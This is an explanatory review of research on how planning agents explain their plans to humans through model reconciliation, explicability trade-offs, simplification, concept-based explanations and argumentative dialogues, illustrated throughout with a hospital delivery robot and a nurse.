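Correcting some, all or none of the nurse's five differences gives 2⁵ = 32 versions of her model. The program checks her unchanged model, then the five versions with one correction, and then up to ten with two, so it needs at most 16 checks to find corrections 1 and 2. Among versions with the same number of corrections, it first tries those that change actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the nurse would expect. It would therefore try the correction about the closed main corridor before the one about the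 battery.

For the stable explanation, the program starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of facts that it can safely leave out:

1. It tries leaving out each fact by itself. Without correction 1, the main corridor looks better than the robot's route. Without correction 2, the lift does, and without correction 4, the service door does. Corrections 3 and 5 make no difference.
2. It rules out every larger set that contains 1, 2 or 4. The nurse could come to know everything except that one fact, and the plan would then look wrong to her.
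3. It tries leaving out 3 and 5 together, which works. The explanation consists of the other three corrections.

This takes seven checks instead of 32.

Each check requires solving a planning problem, so the search slows down as the number of differences grows. Sreedharan and colleagues tested the search on standard planning problems, creating the mental models by deleting random preconditions and effects. For one block-stacking problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The stable explanations usually took longer to find. In a set of block-stacking and rover problems, they took between 5 and 63 minutes, while the minimally complete ones took about two minutes or less.

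The explanations were much shorter than a full list of differences in some problems but not in others. The rover problems had ten differences, and one or two corrections were enough. In the delivery problems, a minimally complete explanation contained four or all five of the five differences, so the search shortened the list by at most one.

A faster version of the search checks only that the plan works in the updated model, that each action contributes something, and that either the plan has a lower cost than before or the plan the human expected no longer works. It doesn't check whether the plan is optimal, so in the hospital it would stop after the correction that the main corridor is closed. The nurse would then know that her expected route is impossible, but she would still think that the lift would have been better. In two of the delivery problems, this version returned three corrections,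 although a complete explanation needs five.

### Explaining that a plan works at all

The definition of model reconciliation assumes that the agent has an optimal plan. Sarwar questions whether explanations require an optimal plan, and points out that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* raises a similar objection, because the people a robot assists may be confused about something other than whether its plan is optimal.

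Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, restate the problem in logic, which lets them drop the assumption. They describe the agent's knowledge by a set of logical statements KB_a and the human's by another set KB_h. Some claim φ, for example that the plan reaches the goal, follows from KB_a but not from KB_h. An explanation is a set of statements ε taken from KB_a such that

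- φ follows from ε, and
- φ also follows from KB_h once the human has added ε and given up whatever contradicts it.

The first condition makes ε a complete argument for φ, so ε may repeat things the human already knows. Vasileiou and colleagues suggest several ways to measure the length of ε, one of which counts only the statements new to the human.

The claim φ can be that the plan is valid or that it is optimal. A plan is valid if the statements allow at least one course of events in which the agent carries out the plan and reaches the goal. A valid plan is optimal if the statements allow no course of events that reaches the goal in fewer steps. This definition of "optimal" counts steps and ignores their costs. The outer corridor and the lift have two legs each, so they would rank equally, and the robot would never mention the noise penalty.

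For hybrid systems, Vasileiou and colleagues explain only why a plan is valid, since finding an optimal one is often infeasible. This makes the method much more widely applicable, but it doesn't explain why one valid plan was preferred to another. The nurse wants to know why the robot preferred the outer corridor. She already agrees that it leads to the ward, so she would learn nothing new from an explanation of why the route is valid.

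On classical problems, neither the logical method nor the search through models was always faster. With plans of six steps, the logical method found an explanation with ten corrections in about 1 second, while the search took about 500. With plans of 26 steps and only two corrections, the logical method took 70 seconds and the search took 1. The logical method was also much faster when the human's model contained several shorter plans that wouldn't really work. With six such plans, it took about 11 seconds, while the search took about 20 minutes. On most of the hybrid problems, the logical method took less than a second.

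### Whether people give and accept such explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies set in a building after a disaster. A robot inside has an up-to-date map, and a human commander outside has one from before the disaster. Rubble may block paths that look open on the old map, and collapsed walls may have opened new ones.

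In the first study, participants played the role of the robot. They saw a teammate's outdated map and the true map with a plan drawn on it. They then marked changes on the teammate's map to show that the plan was correct and optimal. Each participant explained 12 plans. Twelve participants had no further instructions, and most of their explanations corrected every difference between the maps. Ten others were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

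Chakraborti and colleagues expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being asked, and were surprised that they didn't. They suggest this was because the maps had few differences and nobody was in a hurry. So a human colleague might well tell the nurse about the service door and perhaps even the battery. The study doesn't show that people would choose to explain plans by correcting someone's beliefs, because the instructions told them to do so.

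Participants mostly agreed that map changes were necessary to explain their plans, but they were less sure that they were sufficient. The paper's summary table leaves out this reservation. Many participants added written notes, and the researchers describe three interesting kinds of explanation that went beyond their definitions:

- Some people named the other routes that the teammate might have in mind and explained what was wrong with those.
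- Some compared the costs of the routes.
- Some left out facts that the teammate could work out by watching. If a robot has just driven through a passage that looks blocked on the map, nobody needs to tell the commander that it is clear.

The first two kinds suggest that people wanted to state the conclusion as well as the facts. Under the formal definition, the robot could say only "the main corridor is closed and the lift has a noise penalty of 5" and leave the nurse to work out which route was best. Most people would probably add, "so this was the best way."

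In the second study, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps with a plan and had to decide whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could also ask for an explanation, which lost them 5 points, or skip the map without penalty. The explanation was a plan patch, a minimally complete explanation or a full list of differences.

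People who asked for an explanation mostly gave the correct answer, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. But when the explanation was minimally complete or a full list, the correct answer was always "optimal", so someone who just trusted the robot would have got all of these right. The plan patches are better evidence, because on about five of the maps a patch showed only that the plan would work, and people generally noticed that it didn't prove more. The study had no group that judged the same plans without the option of an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped.

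People also asked for explanations at different times than the theory predicts. About 40% of the time, they didn't ask even though the plan was worse than another route on their own map. About a third of the time, they asked even though the plan was optimal on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to people not always finding the best route themselves, although the definition of model reconciliation assumes that they do.

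Vasileiou and colleagues ran a later study that did have a control group. Participants planned a truck delivery on a map with five cities and one fuel pump. The instructions said the truck burned 1 gallon per mile, but it really burned 2. At 1 gallon per mile, the truck could drive straight to its destination, but at 2 it would run out of fuel on the way. After everyone had made a plan, the researchers showed them which of their actions were wrong. One group also got an explanation in pictures and text that included the true fuel consumption. Everyone then tried to correct their plan.

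| | With explanation | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants included | 35 | 37 |
| Corrected their plan | 32 (91%) | 9 (24%) |

This study is the clearest evidence that correcting a false belief helps people, because it measures what they could do afterwards. The result is rather unsurprising, since the explanation supplied the one fact they needed. The participants' models contained only one error, so the study can't show whether a short selection of corrections works better than a complete list. The researchers also wrote the explanation by hand.

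### Doing what the human expects

An agent can avoid some questions by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the human. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati call such a plan explicable because people can explain it to themselves with their existing mental model.

The nurse expects the robot to take the main corridor, which is impossible. The robot can still choose a plan that needs less explanation. If it takes the lift, it only has to tell her that the main corridor is closed, because the lift at 6 is then the best route in her model. If it takes the outer corridor, it also has to tell her about the noise penalty.

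Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, weigh the length of the explanation against the extra cost of the plan. Their agent chooses the plan π and explanation E that minimise

|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R))

where |E| is the number of corrections and α expresses how much the agent minds a worse plan. The plan also has to be optimal in the human's updated model. For the hospital robot, the outer corridor scores 2 + α × 0 = 2 and the lift scores 1 + α × 2. The robot therefore takes the lift if α is below 0.5 and the outer corridor if it is above.

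With a low α, the robot would wake sleeping patients to avoid giving a one-sentence explanation. The nurse would be satisfied because she doesn't know about the noise penalty. The formula uses only the total cost, so it can't distinguish this from a case where the robot just wears out its own tyres. The trade-off makes more sense when communication is difficult. Chakraborti and colleagues mention a rover on Mars with limited bandwidth, and a robot whose software update lets it make complex new movements. That robot could keep to its old movements at first and introduce the new ones gradually to avoid alarming its user.

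In their disaster scenario, the expected plans were expensive:

| Plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost in the robot's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise between the two | 1 | 8.5 |
| Expected by the human | None | 16 |

They also looked at how the 27 participants from the second study above responded to these plans. Participants asked for explanations much less often when the robot did what they expected. Compromise plans shorten the robot's answer, but they hardly changed how often people asked, because they also looked worse than another route on the participants' maps. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious and asking far more often, so a single value of α is unlikely to suit everyone.

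In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan and colleagues treat explaining as part of the plan. Each correction becomes an action with its own cost, and the planner decides which to include. Ordinary actions can also inform an observer. In one example, a robot has to cross a damaged building, and most of its moves cost 10. If a correction costs 1, the robot takes its best route and tells the commander that one passage is clear and another is blocked. If a correction costs 100, it takes a longer route through a door that the commander believes is locked. It doesn't have to explain that the door is unlocked, because the commander sees it open. It still has to mention the blocked passage, or the commander would wonder why it didn't go that way.

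This approach lets an ordinary planner look for the plan and the explanation together. Within the time limit, it solved 39 of 75 test problems, while a search through possible models solved 22. The hospital robot could use the same idea if the nurse were standing by the main corridor. It could drive up to the closed doors and turn round in front of her. It would then only have to tell her about the noise.

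## Differences in reasoning ability and vocabulary

Two corrections are enough for the nurse because she can compare a few routes in her head. But five robots can divide fifty deliveries among themselves in 5⁵⁰ ways, a 35-digit number, even before the order of the trips is considered. If she already knows every closure and penalty, model reconciliation can't help her judge a schedule of that size.

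Often she doesn't need the whole schedule. Suppose she asks why the chilled medicine can't reach her ward by 9:00. If the pharmacy releases it at 8:55 and the quickest trip takes six minutes, no schedule can deliver it before 9:01. She can check this without knowing about the other 49 deliveries.

### Simplifying the model

In *Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler*, Sreedharan and colleagues automate the search for answers of this kind. They measure difficulty by the time someone takes to work out whether a claim holds in a given model. Nobody can calculate that time for a person, so they use substitutes, such as how long a standard planner takes. Their program then searches for a simpler model in which the claim still holds.

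In their example, a robot chef can't bake a cake because it has no whisk. The full model also covers the movements of its arm and the chance of slipping, but the program can strip these out in four ways:

| Simplification | What it does | For the robot chef |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State abstraction | Deletes facts from the model | Ignores the limits on arm movements |
| Determinisation | Lets the agent pick the outcome of each action | Assumes that mixing produces batter |
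| Decomposition | Replaces the goal with a milestone that every plan must reach | Asks for batter instead of a cake |
| Local approximation | Drops actions and facts that can't matter here | Leaves out industrial mixers, which are only in factories |

No simplification makes the task harder, so if the robot can't make batter even in the simplified version, it can't bake a cake in the real one.

However, the simple model overestimates how reliably everything else works. In the example, mixing produces no batter a quarter of the time, even with a whisk. A user who fetched a whisk after hearing the explanation would expect a cake, but might run into failures that the explanation left out. Sreedharan and colleagues want the agent to say that the model is a simplification, but this helps only if the agent also says what is missing.

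They tested the method on 180 people, 30 in each of six groups. Participants read why a journey to an airport couldn't take less than an hour, and then had to work out how to speed it up. The table compares the group that got all four simplifications with the group that got none:

| | Simplified model | Full model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the explanation | 1,493 characters | 4,596 characters |
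| Participants kept, out of 30 | 27 | 21 |
| Gave a correct answer | 22 | 18 |
| Average time, if correct | 238 seconds | 394 seconds |
| Satisfied with the explanation | 85% | 90% |

Reading the extra 3,100 characters takes most people about two minutes, which could account for most of the difference in time. But people who got everything except local approximation read 2,274 characters and took 370 seconds, while those who got everything except abstraction read 3,211 characters and took 300 seconds. Actions unrelated to the question seem to slow people down more than their length alone would.

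The simplified model did not clearly help people find the answer. Of the participants included in the analysis, 81% answered correctly with the simplified model and 86% with the full one. But the analysis excluded anyone who ran out of time or failed a check question, and the full model may have caused some of those exclusions. The group given the full model also reported the highest satisfaction of all six groups, so asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor way to choose its level of detail.

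### Fitting the detail to the person

Doctors explain a diagnosis more technically to a colleague than to a patient, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. A robot may not know how much its user understands, but the user's question gives some evidence. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) presents a method that relies on this evidence, and *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) extends it.

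In one example, a rover returns to its base to recharge before it collects a rock. A lay observer asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. The answer is that taking a sample requires a battery level above 75%. An engineer already knows this, and asks why the rover doesn't charge from its solar cells on the way. The answer is that the solar panels aren't active.

The method assumes that the user's model is a less detailed version of the robot's. It works as follows:

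1. The designer lists the details that a user might not know. Every combination of missing details is a possible version of the user's model, so five details give 32 versions.
2. The user suggests one or more alternative plans. The program keeps only the versions in which these plans work, since the user evidently thinks they do.
3. Among these, the program takes the versions with the least detail. An explanation that rules out the alternatives there also rules them out for anyone who knows more, so the program doesn't need to find out exactly what this user knows.
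4. For each missing detail, the program works out which alternatives it would rule out and how many statements it would take to explain.
5. The program picks the detail that needs the fewest statements per alternative ruled out. It repeats this until no alternatives are left.

Step 5 is a shortcut that can miss the shortest explanation. Suppose an operator suggests three plans. The battery requirement rules out all three but takes six statements, because it affects six actions. A storage limit rules out one plan and takes one statement. The program picks the storage limit first, because it takes one statement per plan ruled out and the battery requirement takes two. It then still needs the battery requirement to rule out the other two plans, so the explanation has seven statements when six would have been enough.

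According to the 2021 paper, the result is never more than ln k times as long as the shortest explanation, where k is the largest number of alternatives that one detail rules out. That can't be quite right, because k is 3 in this example, which gives a limit of 1.10, but the shortcut's seven statements are 1.17 times the shortest explanation's six. The usual limit for this kind of shortcut is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, or 1.83 here. In practice, on satellite problems with four alternatives, the shortcut made explanations only 1.4% longer and cut the search time by 68%.

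Sreedharan and colleagues tested the value of abstraction on 28 students, who played a box-pushing game without knowing its rules. Whenever they tried something impossible, half of them saw a full description of the game's state and rules, and the other half saw only the parts related to a condition they had failed to meet. The group shown less detail finished in 163.5 seconds on average, compared with 200.9 for the other group, and gave lower ratings for mental demand (1.4 compared with 2.9). The groups were small, and the paper reports no statistical test. The program chose the level of detail from the player's mistakes, not from an estimate of expertise, so the study supports giving people less detail but provides little evidence about fitting the detail to the person.

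### When the missing detail is the reason

The 2018 paper also describes a real robot that puts groceries away and asks a person to put the sugar on a high shelf. A lay user who asks why the robot doesn't do this itself is told that the shelf is out of reach. An expert who suggests a particular grip is told that holding the jar lower down would make the robot hit the table.

The lay answer, "out of reach", is simpler but omits that the robot's difficulty depends on where the jar stands. The listener may not realise that moving the jar might solve the problem. Similarly, a designer might decide that noise penalties are too technical for nurses and have the robot say only that the lift is "unsuitable". Nurses would then expect the robot to avoid the lift even when the ward is empty.

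For the nurse's question about the lift, the simplification method guards against this. If the program deleted the noise penalty, the lift would cost 6 and look better than the outer corridor, which costs 9. The simpler model would then not support the answer, so the program would have to put the penalty back. But this protects only the claim the program is trying to support. If the lift were also out of order, the program could explain the choice by the fault alone, and the nurse would be surprised when the lift was repaired and the robot still avoided it.

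### Summarising a policy

Policies are even harder to understand than plans, because they assign an action to every state. Twenty yes/no facts about the hospital give over a million states. Sreedharan and colleagues cite their earlier work, which summarises a policy by its landmarks, the facts that must become true on every path to the goal. They also cite Hayes and Shah, who use short logical formulas to describe the states in which an agent takes a particular action.

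Suppose the hospital robot normally takes the outer corridor, but turns back and takes the lift if it finds a bed in the way. Both routes include loading the medicine and arriving on the ward, so these two steps are landmarks. A list of landmarks is short and always true, but it leaves out the detour, which is the part most likely to puzzle the nurse. The formula "takes the lift when a bed blocks the outer corridor" includes the detour but doesn't explain why the lift is only the second choice.

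### Pictures and text

An explanation can also become easier to follow without losing any facts. In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) compared pictures with text for correcting people's beliefs about a delivery problem. Their program draws a map showing the vehicles and packages in each location. A diagram next to the map shows the preconditions of each action and highlights the ones that the plan fails to meet.

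The study gave 200 people a faulty description of the problem, which either omitted the rule that aeroplanes can fly only between hubs or put the package in the wrong place. The analysis covers the 169 people who made a plan that worked under this description and passed the attention checks. These participants then received a correction, answered seven questions about it and tried to fix their plan.

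| | With pictures | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 86 | 83 |
| Correct answers, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 |
| Fixed their plan | 69.8% | 62.7% |
| Average time to fix it | 203 seconds | 251 seconds |

Only the difference in correct answers is statistically significant (p = 0.02). The paper gives a sample of 193 for that test without explaining where the extra people came from. A screenshot shows that the picture group could also read a text explanation, so the study tests the effect of adding pictures to text.

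Kumar and colleagues expect the difference in how many people fixed their plans to become significant in a larger study. It would if the gap stayed at seven points, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Eleven people answered at least six questions correctly and still failed to fix their plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typing errors, but it may also be easier to answer questions about a correction than to use it.

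Some facts are easier to draw than others. A closed corridor is easy to show on a map, but Kumar and colleagues concede that properties such as a vehicle's capacity don't fit naturally into their pictures. They also measure a plan's cost only by its number of actions. The noise penalty would need its own symbol.

### Explaining a learned agent in the user's words

All these methods start from a model made of readable facts and costs. An agent that learned its policy from images may have no such model, because its network maps pixels to actions and no part of it has to correspond to a fact like "the corridor is closed" or "patients are asleep".

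Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap*, build a small symbolic model of the task from concepts that the user supplies. They need a simulator in which the program can try out actions, but they don't need to know how the agent works inside. One of their examples is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past a skull to reach a key. The agent plans to jump over the skull, at a total cost of 20, and the user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The program answers as follows:

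1. It collects the user's concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", and adds the opposite of each.
2. It trains a classifier to detect each concept, using examples of game states that fit it and states that don't.
3. It runs the user's alternative in the simulator and finds that walking left fails.
4. It lists the concepts that are absent at that moment. Any of them could be the missing precondition.
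5. It tries walking left in many nearby states. Each time this works, it crosses off any listed concept that is absent there too, because a real precondition would have to be present.
6. It reports a concept that is left, in this case that walking left requires there to be no skull on the left.

If the alternative works but costs more, the program looks for concepts that account for the cost. For example, if the user asks why the agent doesn't attack the skull, the program finds the lowest cost of attacking in any state with a skull on the left, and reports that attacking in those states costs at least 500.

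A hospital robot that had learned from camera images could answer the nurse in the same way. If "patients are asleep" were one of her concepts, the program might find that the second leg of the lift route always has a cost of at least 8 when patients are asleep. Adding 3 for the first leg gives 11, which is more than the chosen route's 9. But the program bases this minimum only on the states it tried, and may have missed one with a lower cost. With few trials, it will therefore tend to make the alternative look worse than it is.

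### How sure the program can be

A concept can survive step 5 by coincidence, especially a common one. The program therefore calculates how likely each candidate is to be a real precondition. Suppose a concept is present in a share f of all states, and also in all n states where the action worked. If we start from a probability of 50% and ignore classifier errors, the probability that it is a precondition becomes

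1 / (1 + fⁿ)

Twenty successful trials make this almost certain for a concept present in half of all states, but raise its probability to only 74% for a concept present in 95% of states.

In the tests, the program found the correct precondition or cost every time. Its lowest confidence was 51%, for a very common concept in Montezuma's Revenge, even though it had eliminated every other candidate. A user who saw only that number would probably ignore a correct explanation.

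Nineteen out of 20 students preferred hearing the missing precondition to hearing only which action had failed, and 16 out of 20 preferred an explanation of the cost to a list of the cost of each step. In another experiment, 48 students played a box-pushing game in which they first had to turn on a switch. Those who were told about the missing precondition after a mistake took 44 seconds on average, while those who saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that matter to an agent, took 134 seconds. The map highlighted an area that included the switch but didn't show that it had to be turned on, so it was a rather weak baseline.

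The participants didn't have to supply the concepts. The researchers chose those for Montezuma's Revenge and collected the others from a separate group of students. Six students came up with 25 different concepts for one simple box-pushing game, and seven came up with 38 for another. Getting a usable list from a busy nurse may take some effort.

### When the stand-in does not match the agent

The symbolic model describes what works and what it costs in the simulator. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent makes sound decisions given its own model of the task, but a learned policy may respond to something else. Suppose the lights along the lift route are dim whenever patients are asleep, and the robot has learned to avoid dim corridors. "The lift costs more when patients are asleep" would then be true and would justify the route, but it would not faithfully explain the robot's choice.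 If someone dimmed the lights in the afternoon, the nurse would wrongly expect the robot to take the lift.

The confidence estimate doesn't detect this problem, because it concerns only whether the concept belongs in the symbolic model. Sreedharan and colleagues also warn that explanations built from users' own concepts can easily reinforce what those users already believe. The hospital could test for a mismatch by dimming the simulator's lights while the patients are awake. If the robot still avoids the lift, the explanation has left out what the robot responds to.

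The symbolic model is also only local, because the program tries states close to the agent's plan and the user's alternative. What it learns about one skull may not hold for a skull elsewhere in the game.

### Teaching people new concepts

Sometimes step 5 eliminates every candidate, and the program reports that the user's concepts are not enough to explain the failure. Somebody then has to supply a new concept, which may be one that no human has.

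In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the other. AlphaZero probably learned any concepts behind these disagreements late in its training.

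For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They then searched its network for a pattern of activity that was stronger throughout the chosen line, or weaker if AlphaZero was avoiding something. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept and put it through two tests:

- **Can another program learn it?** They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it then found AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
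- **Is it new to humans?** They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept better than patterns from human games. This eliminated another 27.1% of those left.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both tests.

Four top grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. They solved positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar ones, and then solved more. All four improved at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one example position, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the side of the board where play is concentrated, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side.

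This is encouraging, but four people is a tiny sample, and they were compared with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Schut and colleagues did check for this with the weaker program, which learned much less from random positions than from ones chosen to illustrate a concept. The grandmasters may also have found the same moves for reasons of their own, without acquiring AlphaZero's concept.

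The grandmasters learned from examples, without any definition in words. Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters' exceptional ability to generalise from chess positions. A nurse can't be expected to generalise as well from a robot's camera images of corridors. She might still learn to predict the robot's behaviour from a few well-chosen pictures of corridors it avoids, but she wouldn't be able to explain it.

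## When the agent does not know what the human knows, or the human knows better

Model reconciliation worked for the nurse because the robot had an accurate copy of her beliefs to search. A real robot would rarely have one. She would need far longer to write down everything she believes about the hospital than to listen to a few unnecessary facts. Watching her wouldn't be enough either. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people's behaviour only reveals how they see their own task, whereas the robot needs to know what they believe about the robot. If she walks through a door every morning, the robot learns that she can open it, but not whether she thinks the robot can.

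### One explanation for every possible nurse

Suppose the robot is unsure about two of the nurse's beliefs. From dealing with other staff, it estimates an 80% chance that she thinks the main corridor is open and a 90% chance that she doesn't know about the noise penalty. If the two are independent, there are four possible versions of her mental model:

| What she may believe | Probability | Best route in her model | Corrections she needs |
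| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor open, no penalty | 72% | Main corridor (4) | Closure and penalty |
| Corridor open, penalty of 5 | 8% | Main corridor (4) | Closure |
| Corridor closed, no penalty | 18% | Lift (6) | Penalty |
| Corridor closed, penalty of 5 | 2% | Outer corridor (9) | None |

Sreedharan and colleagues define the robustness of an explanation E as the total probability of the versions in which it works:

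R(E) = Σ P(M)

where the sum runs over every version M in which the robot's plan is optimal once the human has accepted E. Mentioning only the closure has a robustness of 10%, because it works only if she already knows about the penalty. Mentioning only the penalty has a robustness of 20%. Mentioning both works in all four versions, and an explanation with a robustness of 100% is called conformant.

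Each further uncertain belief doubles the number of versions, but the program needs to check only two: the easiest, where every uncertain belief takes the value that makes the goal easiest to reach, and the hardest, where every one takes the value that makes it hardest. If the robot's plan is optimal in the easiest version and still works in the hardest, it is optimal in every version in between. The program therefore adds corrections until the plan passes both checks. The method covers uncertain preconditions, effects and facts about the start and goal. It would also cover the noise penalty here, because the robot's own route costs 9 in every version.

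The same method can produce one explanation for several people by treating their different beliefs as uncertainty about what a single person believes. But this explanation tells people things they already know, which Sreedharan and colleagues warn can be annoying and may reduce trust.

### Asking before explaining

The robot could ask the nurse what she believes and then leave out of its explanation whatever she doesn't need. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a conditional explanation, a branching plan for the conversation in which each step is either a question or a correction, and the nurse's answers determine what comes next.

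An ordinary search would never choose to ask. If the robot asks whether she thinks the corridor is open, she needs two corrections if she says yes and at least one if she says no. The search adds up both branches, which gives 3, while stating both facts straight away costs only 2. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore give less weight to the worse branch. The score of a question becomes

(cost of the better branch) + γ × (cost of the worse branch)

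where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.25, asking scores 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, so the robot asks.

This formula ignores how likely each answer is. The nurse has an 80% chance of saying yes, so the question saves only 0.2 corrections on average, and she has to answer it first. Questions are more useful when one answer makes several corrections unnecessary. "Which way did you expect me to go?" is a good candidate. If she says "by the lift", she must already know about the closure but not the penalty, so she needs only one correction.

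The wording of the agent's question also matters. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot asks a commander whether she is aware that a path has collapsed. She learns of the collapse from the question itself, whatever she answers.

### Learning from how people react

Sometimes the robot has no estimate of people's beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that it could learn which explanations satisfy people without working out why. People see plans alongside facts about the robot's model and label whether each step makes sense. A program learns to predict these labels, then searches for the set of facts that is easiest to communicate and that it predicts will make sense of every step.

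Nurses on the ward might label the robot's turn away from the lift as odd until they hear about the sleeping patients. The program would then learn to mention the patients, even though it does not represent what any nurse believes.

This relies on future listeners resembling the people who supplied the labels. The program also learns only what stops people from finding a step odd, and they may still not understand it. If nurses stopped questioning the route whenever the robot mentioned its battery, the program would learn to mention the battery, whether or not the battery explained the route.

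### Explaining by argument

In all these methods, the robot still decides what the nurse should hear. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method in which the human directs the explanation by questioning and challenging it, and the agent needs no model of the human.

The method uses a strict definition of an argument. An argument for a claim is a set of statements that is consistent, implies the claim, and would no longer imply it if any statement were removed. Two arguments are counterarguments to each other if their statements can't all be true. The two sides take turns, with four possible moves:

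| Move | Who can make it | When it is allowed | For the hospital robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | The human | To open the dialogue, or to question a statement the agent has relied on | Why is the outer corridor the best route? |
| Support | The agent | In reply to a query, if it has a new argument | The main corridor is closed, the lift costs 11 and the outer corridor costs 9 |
| Refute | Either | When they have a new counterargument | The lift costs 6, because each leg costs 3 |
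| Understand | Either | When they have no other move | The human has nothing left to ask or dispute |

The robot could refute the nurse's objection about the lift by mentioning the noise penalty. She could then question the penalty, and the robot would support it by saying patients are asleep along the second leg. The dialogue ends when she says she understands. It always ends, because both sides have a limited number of arguments and can't repeat them.

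The last move is "understand" rather than "agree" because Vasileiou and colleagues want the human to see the decision from the agent's point of view, even if the human still objects to it. They also prove that every finished dialogue succeeds, meaning that the agent's decision follows from the human's picture of the agent's knowledge once the agent's arguments have been added to it. This must be true because the agent's arguments imply its decision, so the proof doesn't show whether a real person would understand the decision.

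In their worked example, the human makes an objection the agent can't answer. Both sides then say they understand, and the dialogue counts as a success. The agent doesn't change its mind, even though the human may have been right.

Vasileiou and colleagues tested the method on 97 people, who had to find out why a household robot called Roomie had no internet connection. About half received a single explanation computed by model reconciliation. The others could choose from four prepared questions and stop whenever they liked. Everyone then took a four-question multiple-choice test and rated their satisfaction.

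| | Single explanation | Dialogue | Dialogue, one question | Dialogue, several questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 49 | 48 | 11 | 37 |
| Correct answers, out of 4 | 0.30 | 2.60 | 1.18 | 3.02 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.94 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 3.74 |

The very large difference in correct answers probably has little to do with argument. The test covered four separate problems, such as an expired licence and a low battery, and people who could ask more questions could find out about more of them. A single explanation that listed all four problems might have done just as well. Each test question had four options, so people who guessed would have averaged 1 correct answer. The first group averaged 0.30, which suggests that something in the scenario or the explanation pointed them towards wrong answers. One of the three satisfaction questions was whether people would have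 liked to ask more questions, which favours the group that could.

Vasileiou and colleagues also simulated dialogues between programs that each held up to 800,000 statements. They measured understanding by how similar the two sets of statements became, and dialogue did better than a single explanation in 62 of 64 comparisons. By this measure, the nurse would understand the robot's route better if she learned its battery level. The longest dialogues averaged 556 moves, too many to be practical for a nurse.

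Sarwar's method for hybrid systems explains to someone who thinks a task has a solution why it has none. It refutes the human's plans one after another instead of exchanging arguments. The program takes a path to the goal from the human's model and checks whether it is possible in the agent's, first the discrete steps and then the continuous quantities. If the path fails on the quantities, the program looks for an irreducible infeasible set, which is a set of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one of them were dropped. For example, a robot can't cover 60 metres in 50 seconds at a top speed of 1 metre per second. The program tells the human about the conflict and moves on to the next path. Sarwar tested the method on warehouse automation and a system that monitors water levels. The method still requires a model of the human's beliefs, but a person who is present could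 suggest the paths instead.

### Language models that guess the gap

A person's question is itself evidence of what they believe. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues use a language model to work out from a single question where a user and a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair disagree. If the user asks why the robot can't do something with an object, the program goes through these steps:

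1. It extracts the action and the object from the question, and looks for the object in the robot's database. If the object isn't there, the robot explains that it doesn't know this kind of object.
2. It checks whether the robot can perform the action right now. If so, there is no disagreement, and the robot says that it can.
3. It checks whether the robot has detected the object in the current scene. If not, the robot says so.
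4. It looks for the action among those with an unmet precondition. If it finds the action there, the robot names the precondition. If not, the robot explains that it was never trained to do this.

The language model matches phrases such as "greenish cup" to the robot's labels, in this case "green_mug". If the nurse asked why the robot can't use the main corridor, step 4 would find the closure. But the method handles only questions about why something is impossible. It couldn't explain why the robot chose the outer corridor over the lift, and the researchers leave questions about the best plan to future work.

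They tested the system on 40 cases, running each three times:

| Task | Cases | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explain that an object hasn't been detected | 13 | 100% |
| Explain an unmet precondition | 11 | 79% |
| Suggest how to detect a missing object | 16 | 78% |

Many of the errors in the second task came from odd names in the robot's database. The database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised accuracy to 92%. The language model was small and dated from mid-2025, so a current one would probably do better. A version given the camera image but not the robot's models did considerably worse, as one would expect, because a picture of a mug can't show that the robot has failed to detect it.

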